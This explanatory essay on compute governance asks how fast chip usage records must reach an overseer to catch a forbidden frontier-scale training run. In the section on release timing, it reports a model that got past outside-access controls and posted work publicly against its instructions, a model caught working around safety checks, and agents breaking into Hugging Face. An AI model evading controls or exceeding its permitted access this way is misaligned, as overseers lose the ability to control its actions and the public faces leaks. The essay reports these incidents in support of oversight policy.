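# How quickly AI chip usage data must reach an overseer to catch a frontier-scale training run

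## Usage records and the parts of a reporting delay

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers train advanced AI models in data centres full of specialised chips. An authority can count these chips, find them and cut off access to them, whereas anyone can copy data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this case and discusses, among other measures, requiring AI developers and cloud companies to report how much computing they use for training. An authority may learn from such reports that somebody is training a model in breach of a law or treaty, but it may learn this only after the model is finished and in use. Few researchers have asked how often the reports must arrive to prevent that.

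The *overseer* is the regulator, international body or other state that receives the records and may act on them. The *operator* is the company or government that runs the chips and must report on them. Researchers often call the overseer the Verifier and the operator the Prover.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, in a fixed arrangement. During training, computers run data through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this thousands or millions of times. A *training run* is the whole process from the first adjustment to the last, and anyone who copies the final weights has the trained model.

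The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

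A *compute threshold* is the amount of computation above which a training run falls under a rule. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission. The United States set one at 10²⁶ FLOP in an executive order of October 2023. The government rescinded that order in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Heim and Koessler regard such thresholds as a first filter. A large total suggests that a model may have powerful capabilities and deserves a closer look to determine whether it is dangerous.

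Totals of this size require many chips. At their rated speed, one A100 would take about a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand would take a little over five weeks. A real run would take longer because the chips spend part of every training step exchanging results. More chips would shorten the run, but they are expensive and scarce. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. So developers run the chips they have for weeks or months. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the Swiss model of the same name, a run of 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips.

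A rule may allow large runs on condition that the developer announces them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines such a scheme, in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips checks for the notice before granting access. Under such a scheme, a run above the threshold is forbidden if it starts without notice or despite a refusal. The overseer has to find forbidden runs in the chips' usage records.

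### What a usage record can and cannot show

A *usage record* is a log of what a chip or a cluster of chips did and for how long, without the model or its data. Even a very sparse record can be enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and the traffic into and out of the chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models, and five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. It mistook about 3% of other workloads for training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised workloads.

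Cloud companies can also track the amount of computing, since they already record chip-hours for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judge that these companies could estimate the number of operations behind a large job, but see no current way to verify its code or data without looking at them directly. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Usage records can therefore help enforce a rule about the size of runs, but are of little help with a rule about their content.

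Some proposals would have operators keep far more than usage records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a registry of everything needed to repeat a training run, including its data and intermediate copies of the weights. An overseer would probably want this material only after finding something suspicious in the usage records.

Usage records cover only the chips that report, so they miss hidden clusters. An operator can also split a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a job below the threshold, and the overseer must then combine their records. The operator may also falsify the log. Rahman and Tajdari assume protected hardware that prevents the operator from switching off the counters or feeding in false readings, which software alone cannot guarantee.

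### Stream, upload or visit

The overseer can receive usage records as a continuous stream. Shavit sketches a strict version in which a chip signs each log entry, sends it to a central server that the overseer trusts, and must wait for the server to acknowledge receipt before resuming work. His log entries are fingerprints of the model's weights, but the same channel could carry usage records.

The operator can instead store the records and upload them on a fixed schedule, such as daily or monthly. The time between uploads is the *reporting interval*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds its framework around periodic checks whose frequency can be chosen.

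An inspector can also collect the records in person, in which case the reporting interval is the time between visits. In Shavit's design, the chip can keep its log in memory that only its built-in software can write to, which suits a data centre with no outside connection. Visits also help reveal tampering. A determined operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat the protections on remote reports, but most such attacks do physical damage that an inspector would notice.

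### One forbidden run, from start to stop

Suppose an operator uploads its records once a month and begins a forbidden run right after an upload. The days in the table below are invented and only illustrate the order of events.

| Event | Day | What takes up the time before it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0 | |
| Recognisable signal | 1 | The chips work long enough to leave a distinctive trace |
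| Next report | 30 | The record sits with the operator |
| End of analysis | 32 | Transfer and search of the records |
| Confirmed finding | 42 | Questions to the operator, further evidence |
| Order to stop | 45 | Decision and legal steps |
| Actual stop | 49 | Delivery of the order, compliance or force |

The *detection delay*, D, is the time from the start of the run to the confirmed finding, 42 days in this example. The *action time*, A, is the time from the confirmed finding until the run stops or the overseer responds, here 7 days. The *available time*, W, is the time from the start of the run to the event the overseer must act before, such as the end of training. D + A must be less than W. If the event is the end of a 90-day run, the overseer in the example succeeds with 41 days to spare. The overseer fails if the event is a copy of half-trained weights leaving the building on day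 40, two days before the finding is confirmed.

Collecting enough data to detect a training run can take only minutes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied the power draw of a whole facility, which a meter outside the operator's control could measure. Chips in a training run alternate between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their method recognised at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of measurements. The strongest disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. These results come from simulated data, and detection may be harder in a real facility.

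Once an overseer has evidence of training, it must also judge the run's size to tell whether the run is forbidden. It can wait until the logged operations add up to the threshold. The time a given cluster needs to reach that point is its *crossing time*. Or the overseer can become suspicious earlier, based on the number of chips working in step, and accept that the run has not yet crossed the threshold.

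False alarms can also add to the delay. Kimpson and colleagues set their five-minute test to a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 such windows, so a compliant data centre would trigger about three alarms a day if the overseer treated every window as a separate test. Their day-long test has a lower rate, 0.1%, but non-training work with a similar rhythm can also set it off. A sensible overseer would not shut down a data centre on the first alarm, so confirmation may take longer than everything the software does. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster, and partial penalties. An overseer that can order a pause on suspicion can halt the run before it is certain, so it need not fit the whole confirmation stage into W.

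### The interval and the worst case

The detection delay thus has four parts, of which the reporting interval governs one. Write *s* for the time to a recognisable signal, *R* for the reporting interval, *p* for transfer and analysis, and *c* for confirmation. If the overseer recognises the signal in the first report that contains it, the longest possible delay is

D = s + R + p + c.

In the table, the wait for the report accounts for most of the 49 days. Daily uploads would remove nearly all of that wait, but analysis, confirmation and action would still take 19 days. An overseer that needs half a year to confirm a finding gains very little from hourly records. The formula also slightly underestimates the delay, because if the overseer's software misses a signal in one report, it may have to wait another reporting interval to detect it.

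It is tempting to put half an interval into the formula, since that is the average wait when runs start at random moments. For an overseer this is probably the wrong number. An operator who plans a violation knows the delivery schedule and can start just after a report has gone out. Shavit assumes an operator of roughly this type, one who breaks the rule only if it can still appear compliant. He has the chips save their logs at random moments for a related reason: just before a scheduled one, the operator could swap the real weights for fake ones. (Strictly, the worst moment to start is a little *before* a report, too late to leave a recognisable trace in it. This is where the separate *s* in the formula comes from, and when the signal takes minutes it hardly matters.)

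The average wait is misleading even if no operator times its run around the collection schedule. If the other delays leave room for a wait of exactly half the interval between collections, the overseer will be late for about half of all runs that start at random times. Unannounced collection at irregular times makes it harder for an operator to time a run, but the maximum delay the overseer can guarantee still depends on the longest gap the schedule allows.

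### Who the overseer is

Shavit distinguishes two settings, and the difference affects both D and A. A domestic regulator has power over the operator and can require records, impose civil and criminal penalties, and order a cloud company to cut off a customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates cutting off a customer as highly feasible and already in wide use. For such an overseer, A depends mostly on procedure.

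A foreign state or an international body usually has no such power. Baker and colleagues therefore separate verification from enforcement, as nuclear non-proliferation does. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and mainly refers apparent violations to states. Baker and colleagues list several options for a state that finds a serious breach, including breaking the agreement in return, sanctions, export controls, and cyber or physical attack. These would harm both sides, and ideally the threat of them would deter the violation. If it does not, A may end with a response while the run continues.

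D is likely to be longer as well. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that trust between the parties may be limited in the international case, so a foreign overseer has more reason to doubt a record and more to check before confirming a finding. Hardware that both sides trust would help, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for developing it range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

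The host country's government may also notice a violation sooner than an international overseer would, and Baker and colleagues suggest that under an agreement it could be expected to report what it finds. The warning would then go first to the domestic regulator and from there to the foreign overseer, whose D includes the time taken by both steps. If the host government is itself behind the run, it will not report it, and the foreign overseer must rely on its own meters, inspectors and intelligence.

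## Choosing the event that detection must come before

An overseer cannot calculate the available time, W, until it decides which event marks the end of W. There are five obvious candidates: the run crosses the compute threshold, training ends, somebody copies the weights, the operator starts using the model in-house, and the operator releases it. These usually happen in this order, but an operator can use an early version of a model while still training the final one, and anyone with access can copy the weights at any time.

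### What the overseer loses at each event

An overseer that stops a run before it crosses the threshold prevents the violation, but has no violation to prove yet. Shavit notes that traces from the first part of a run don't incriminate the operator, who could have stopped there. For a threshold of H FLOP, his inspection scheme is therefore designed to reliably catch only runs that reach 2H, because the whole second half of such a run leaves traces of a model already over the limit. An overseer that wants to act sooner can set the alarm at a fraction of H and check chips on a rolling basis. Setting it at H/2 extends coverage to every run that reaches H, but the overseer will then also spend time on operators who intended to stop at 0.9H and have broken no rule.

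The overseer loses little of practical value when a run crosses the threshold, because a model does not suddenly become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP. Shavit cites research suggesting that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as computation grows, and infers that missing a run of less than twice the limit may do limited harm. The crossing also gives the overseer a firm legal basis for an order. The time left in the run after that depends on how much computation the operator plans to use. At constant speed, a 90-day run that ends at 1.2 times the threshold crosses it on day 75, while one that ends at ten times the threshold crosses it on day 9.

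While training continues, the overseer can stop the model from improving by ordering a pause or having a cloud company cut off the customer's access to chips. Once training has ended, these measures have no effect on the finished model. The cluster has moved on to other jobs, and the overseer has to find a file, which is much harder to locate than a data center. Acting late in a run can also leave the operator with a mostly trained model, because operators save copies of the weights throughout in case hardware fails. A copy from day 80 of a 90-day run already has eight-ninths of the computation behind it. An overseer that considers a half-trained model too dangerous to leave with the operator should set its deadline at day 45 of such a run.

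The end of training is also hard to date precisely. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data, which is called *pretraining*. In *post-training* they adjust its behaviour and extend its skills, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Post-training can continue while people are already using the model. OpenAI has given no end date for the training of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had held back large reinforcement-learning runs meant for future versions of Astra, and it restarted one on 28 August, six days before it released Astra. For a rule about dangerous models, the safer date is when the first usable version exists, which may be weeks before the last adjustment.

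Before anyone copies the weights, the overseer can still have them deleted or locked away. Afterwards it can never be sure that it has found every copy. Shavit warns that people can copy the weights without detection and run the model on consumer hardware, because using a model requires far less communication between chips than training it. (A frontier model of 2026 would probably need more than a gaming computer, but nothing like the cluster that trained it.)

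Copying of the weights is hard to use as a deadline because the overseer will rarely see it happen. In a usage record, it would probably look much like a routine backup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company now encrypts Astra's saved weights and restricts access to them. These measures help against thieves, but not against an operator that breaks the rules itself, because it holds the keys. A cautious overseer has to assume that such an operator copied the weights as soon as they were worth copying.

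The operator usually first benefits from a model by using it internally. The overseer can insist on safety tests or changes to the model before that use begins, but once it has begun, the overseer can stop further use without being able to take back what the model has already produced. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a published assessment of the model's abilities and safety) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A list of such flaws would stay useful to an attacker until somebody repaired them, even if the overseer had the model deleted. Scientific results also last. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that an internal version of Astra settled ten questions from mathematics and theoretical computer science that researchers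 had been unable to settle for ten years or more. OpenAI announced this a month before it released the model.

Until the model is released, the overseer can still protect the public from misuse by outsiders. How much of that ability it loses at release depends on how the operator releases the model. If the operator publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, anyone can get a copy, and no order can recall the copies. If customers can use the model only through the operator's servers, the operator can cut off their access the next day.

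### Information or warning

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that detection must come before the operator has trained and copied the model. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement between the United States and China. Each side must declare in advance any training run above a threshold and accept monitoring of it. The agreement gives each side notice of what the other is building, so that neither is surprised into an emergency mobilisation, but it does not limit what the models can do.

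Such an agreement gives its parties time to respond. Daley points out that a large run needs chips, power and coordination, so it can produce evidence before the model is complete. If monitors find the run only after the operator has trained and copied the model, that time is gone, and the finding "provides information, not a warning". He concludes that the chips must produce proof of their activity continuously, or at least during training, and that the parties need a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. They should also agree in advance on escalating consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

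Daley's argument is convincing for the agreement he describes, but its strength depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. He considers the agreement most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will become durable. In that situation, detecting a run late still has some value. If a rival learns of a 90-day run on day 30 and immediately starts an equal run, it will finish 30 days behind. If it learns on day 120, a month after training ends, it will finish 120 days behind. The longer delay is worse, perhaps much worse, but the loss grows day by day and does not jump when training ends. If even a short lead is decisive, 30 days may already be too many, and Daley doubts that the leading side would then have any reason to accept monitoring.

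A sudden loss does occur if the rival would respond by demanding that the model be destroyed, since one hidden copy defeats that demand. Daley's sentence is about a model that the operator has both trained and copied. After training but before copying, an overseer with access to the weights could still contain them, though a foreign overseer will rarely be able to tell whether it is in that interval.

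Shavit's scheme accepts findings that come after training. In his worked example, the overseer inspects enough chips to have a 90% chance of catching a large run within 30 days of its end. A regulator can still act on such a finding by fining the company or prosecuting its managers, even long after they have trained and sold the model, provided that the records survive. Existing copies of the weights don't prevent this, because the penalty falls on the operator.

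The prospect of a penalty can also prevent the run. The kind of operator Shavit assumes will not start if it expects the overseer to find out eventually, and the delay matters mainly because of what the operator could gain in the meantime. Deterrence fails if the operator expects the model to put it beyond punishment, as a government racing another government may, or a company that faces ruin if it falls behind. Relying on deterrence alone is therefore least effective against these operators, which also have the most reason to begin a forbidden run.

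The other argument for tolerating a late finding is that a model can be recalled after release. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the models' system card, records that access to both was suspended on 12 June 2026, after an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. An order against an illegally trained model could work in the same way.

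The recall depended on customers using the model through a service, without holding the weights, and on the developer being within reach of US law and obeying. A forbidden run may not meet these conditions. An order that shuts out customers also does not by itself stop the developer's own staff from using the model. Recall may therefore be acceptable to a regulator worried about criminals among the customers, but it comes too late for one worried about what the developer is doing.

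### How long the release gap is

If release is the deadline, W grows by the *release gap*, the time from the end of training to public release. This gap can be long. OpenAI reportedly finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. An overseer that discovered the run in late December 2022 would still have had more than two months before the public release.

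Developers now seldom say when training ended, so for later models the gap between the end of training and release has to be estimated from other evidence. One source is early use by employees or outside testers, since the model must exist in some working form by then. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. In late March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified Spud as GPT-5.5 and mentioned that some Nvidia employees had tested it for several weeks. Post-training probably took up part of that month, so the gap between the end of training and release was shorter.

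The earliest firm date for Astra is 1 August 2026, when OpenAI announced the ten mathematical results. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The table also includes an experimental OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods. It marks a date as "proxy" when that date stands in for an earlier or later one that the developer has not given.

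| Model | End of training | First known use or outside test | Release | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (reported) | Unknown | March 2023 | About 7 months from the end of training |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | About 10 July 2025, outside test (proxy for first use) | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks from first use |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | 24 February 2026, internal use of an early version | 7 April 2026, to partners only | 6 weeks from first internal release to partner access |
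| GPT-5.5 | By 24 March 2026, pretraining only (proxy) | Some weeks before release, outside test | 23 April 2026 | At least 30 days from the end of pretraining |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Unknown | By about 20 May 2026 (proxy) | None by 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months from first use |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | By 1 August 2026, internal use (proxy) | 3 September 2026, limited at first | At least 33 days from first use |

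The recent figures are mostly smaller than GPT-4's, but they start from different events and several are minimums, so they cannot establish a trend. They do show that an overseer should not count on a seven-month gap. For a 90-day run, W is 90 days if the deadline is the end of training, about 120 days with a one-month release gap, and about 300 days with a gap like GPT-4's. Setting the deadline at release instead of the end of training therefore adds about 30 days in the first case and 210 in the second, while switching from monthly to daily reports shortens the worst-case detection delay by about 29 days.

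The figures also come from developers that announced their models. These developers spent part of the time between training and release on testing and protection. OpenAI, for example, delayed Astra's release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. An operator hiding a forbidden run can skip that work and release the model the day after training ends, or keep the model to itself.

Even lawful developers sometimes hold a model back from general release. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to partners that maintain important software, for use in cybersecurity. If an overseer had set its detection deadline at general release, the deadline would never have arrived, although Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February. In 2025 OpenAI had a model that could solve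 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone* described it as part of an internal research track, separate from GPT-5, with no public release expected soon.

A model can also cause trouble before its release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes incidents with the long-running model in the table. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model often kept looking for ways around restrictions when earlier models would have given up. In one case it got past controls on outside access and posted its work on a public website, although its instructions were to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed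 this behaviour.

OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that examines the whole course of a task, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. It restored limited access several weeks before the July post. A pause could therefore still stop the model after internal use had begun, but it could not undo everything. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The leaked method was an improvement to a training technique for a public contest. A leak of dangerous software would have been much more serious, and it would have happened before any release date.

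Anthropic has also seen unwanted behaviour during internal deployment. It reports in the Mythos 5.1 system card that its monitoring caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to put protections in place earlier. Before opening Mythos Preview to widespread internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems, the first time it had done so. On 7 August, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. If developers consider internal use risky enough to delay, an overseer concerned with the same risks has little reason to treat release as its deadline.

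### Matching the deadline to the remedy

Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Negotiators could easily disagree over reporting intervals for the same reason. The overseer can narrow the dispute by asking what it would do with a finding.

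The overseer should take the remedy it would really use and go through the events in the order they are likely to happen, until it reaches one after which that remedy no longer works. That event ends W. The overseer must both detect the run and finish acting by then, so a finding made just before the event is too late in practice.

| Remedy | Event that ends W |
|---|---|
| Stop the run below the limit | The run crosses the threshold |
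| Pause the run or cut off its chips | Training ends, or reaches the point at which a partly trained model is already too dangerous |
| Delete the weights or lock them away | Somebody makes a copy outside the overseer's control |
| Require tests or changes before anyone relies on the model | Internal use begins |
| Keep the model from the public | The operator releases it |
| Suspend customers' access to a hosted model | The weights leave the operator's control |
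| Fine or prosecute the operator | None of the five, while the records survive and the operator is within reach |

The same run can therefore have different deadlines for different overseers. A domestic regulator that mainly fears misuse by customers, and can have a hosted model withdrawn, may accept detection after release. If the regulator fears what the developer will do with the model in-house, W ends when internal use begins, which can happen while the developer is still working on the final version, as it did with Mythos Preview.

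A foreign state usually cannot order a company to delete weights or withdraw a model, so it may instead want to begin its own countermeasures before the operator can benefit from the model. Since it cannot see when copying or internal use begins, its deadline should probably be the end of training at the latest, or earlier if partly trained weights would already be useful. An overseer that has several remedies with different deadlines should calculate W for the one it depends on to prevent the worst harm. For example, a regulator that fears theft of the weights needs reports in time to secure them, because fining the operator a year later would do little to help.

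## Measuring how long training runs last

An overseer that wants to stop a run before training ends needs to know how long training takes. If it wants to act when the run crosses a compute threshold, it needs to know how long the run takes to reach that threshold, which can be far shorter. xAI's Grok 3 trained for about 90 days. If it used compute at a constant rate, it would have passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day.

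### How long past runs took

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and chips, lists the training time and total FLOP of notable models published between 2010 and July 2025. Six of the models with a known training time used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and all six trained for 89 to 104 days. The table shows three of them and the smaller Swiss model Apertus. The chip counts for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 come from *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission. The chip count for Grok 3 and the last column are calculated from the training time and total FLOP, and the last column assumes constant speed.

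| Model | Year | Chips | Days | Total FLOP | Day on which the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 25,000 A100 (reported) | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 23 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | About 110,000 H100 (implied, at 40% of rated speed) | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 |
| Apertus | 2025 | 4,096 | About 90 | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | Never |

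A large run can take much more or less than 90 days, depending on the cluster. Two slightly smaller runs in Epoch's list, ByteDance's MegaScale and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-180B, each used a little under 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but MegaScale took 21 days and Falcon took 180.

Newer chips also make short runs possible. Microsoft pretrained its model MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, a generation after the H100. Failures, checkpoint saving and slowdowns took up 51 hours, about a tenth of the total, which implies that pretraining lasted around three weeks. Microsoft then continued training on half as many chips.

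In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5, so it has doubled roughly every two years. Epoch fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date for 38 language models that had known training times and were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch finds slower growth of 1.2 times a year.

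It is unclear whether the largest runs are still getting longer. Epoch lists training times of 15 days for GPT-3, 64 for Google's PaLM and 95 for GPT-4. If training times had kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year after GPT-4 was published in March 2023, a comparable run would have taken about 180 days by February 2025, when xAI published Grok 3. Grok 3 took half that. These models are too few to refute a trend fitted to 38, and the developers that disclose their training times may not be typical. Still, an overseer should be wary of counting on longer runs to give it more time.

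Nobody seems to have published a firm estimate of total FLOP or training time for the closed frontier models of 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, in its largest run so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it the company's first run on that many. Neither article gives the length of the run. One informal guess puts the pretraining of the largest 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but it is based on the hardware developers probably had, so it is not an independent check on how long they trained.

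### Why runs do not last for years

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates when a developer with a fixed budget should start training to get the best possible model by a fixed date. Waiting leaves less time for training, but the same money then buys better chips, and the developer can use better algorithms.

Let the useful computation that a dollar buys grow at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run that starts at time *S* and ends at the deadline *T* then achieves an amount proportional to

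e^(gS) × (T − S).

A short delay raises the first factor at a proportional rate of *g* and lowers the second at a rate of 1/(T − S). The two effects cancel when the run lasts

T − S = 1/g.

A longer run loses to a rival that starts later with better technology and finishes on the same day.

The result depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Epoch's update of this calculation assumes that each year computing per dollar grows 1.35-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.30 and 1.10, so *g* is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year. If only chips improved, the best length would be more than three years.

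Extrapolating the trend, Epoch expects frontier runs to reach the ceiling on their length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers must either accept slower growth or use more chips at once.

However, an operator can make a run much longer or shorter than the ideal and lose little useful computation. At Epoch's growth rates, a run of either six or twelve months achieves about 94% as much useful computation by the deadline as a run of 8.6 months on the same budget. Even a three-month run achieves about two thirds as much. An operator that cannot buy new chips, for example because of export controls, also has no better hardware to wait for. Some runs have already exceeded the central estimate. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a game-playing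 system published in 2019, for 296 days.

Growing budgets can also shorten the best run, because a developer that expects more money next year has another reason to wait before starting. At the growth rates Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022, the best run lasts 6.5 months. If the developer can add newly bought chips during the run, it doesn't need to wait for the money, and the best run lasts 10.2 months. Epoch thinks developers can add chips this way with some engineering effort, so its main estimate leaves out budget growth.

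Rented chips are more worrying for an overseer. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer that rents a small share of the available chips should wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware. Their largest runs probably need too much of the market for this strategy to work fully, but a forbidden run just above a fixed threshold might be small enough.

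Developers do not seem to plan their runs as the formula assumes. A 2023 comparison with 95 past runs found that the average run used a chip released two and a half years earlier, with about half the computing power per dollar of the best available. New data-centre chips come out only every year or two, so a delay of a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. A developer can also keep using its chips after the run, so buying them shortly before the deadline wastes less money than the formula implies. People involved with EleutherAI, an open research group, said that they and other researchers did not generally delay training to wait for better chips. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which fits most versions of the ceiling but also many other explanations.

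Epoch has replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. This seems reasonable because a model trained for two years would have to compete with models trained more recently on better technology, even though the formula describes poorly how developers decide.

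Commercial pressure can keep runs well below any such limit. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could have trained it for longer, but probably chose not to because of competition. An overseer needs to know the shortest W it is likely to have in order to choose a reporting interval, and the limit only indicates the longest.

### How to calculate the crossing time

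An overseer can work out the crossing time before a run starts if it knows how many chips the operator has. Erben and colleagues express the total FLOP of a run as the number of chips, times the rated speed of each chip, times the training time, times *utilisation*, the fraction of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. Solving for time gives

crossing time = compute threshold / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation).

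An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so they take 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The next table repeats the calculation for other clusters and thresholds.

| H100 chips, or their equivalent | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
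|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 141 days | 3.9 years | 19 years |
| 16,000 | 18 days | 181 days | 2.5 years |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 145 days |
| 250,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 58 days |
| 760,000 | 9 hours | 3.8 days | 19 days |

The smallest cluster is the size of the one the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's H800 chips have the same rated speed as the H100 but slower connections. The row for 250,000 roughly represents Astra's cluster, where OpenAI used Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in the same number format. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on such a cluster would last about five months but pass 10²⁶ FLOP before the end of the second week.

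These estimates depend on the assumed utilisation, which Erben and colleagues say usually ranges from 20% to 60%. The figures for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 imply 33% and 30% respectively. At 30%, Llama 3.1 took about 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the formula gives 18 days for a cluster of almost the same size at 40%. An overseer that relies on Llama's utilisation will be late if the next operator runs its chips more efficiently.

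The number format matters at least as much. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed, and training with 8-bit numbers loses little quality if the developer can keep it stable. With 8-bit numbers and 60% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 hours and 10²⁶ in just under ten days, a third of the time in the table. Erben and colleagues recommend using the rated speed for the smallest format when an overseer cannot separate jobs that share a chip. This overstates the total, which is safer for a warning system than understating it.

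The overseer could also estimate a run's size from the model. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of data, so the total is roughly 6 × active weights × tokens. The overseer could use this estimate to check the operator's declaration, but it requires details that usage records leave out and developers often keep secret. Where it has been possible to compare this method with an estimate from chip counts and hours, the two have agreed to within a factor of two. An overseer that has only chip counts and hours should therefore allow for a run crossing the threshold in perhaps half the estimated time.

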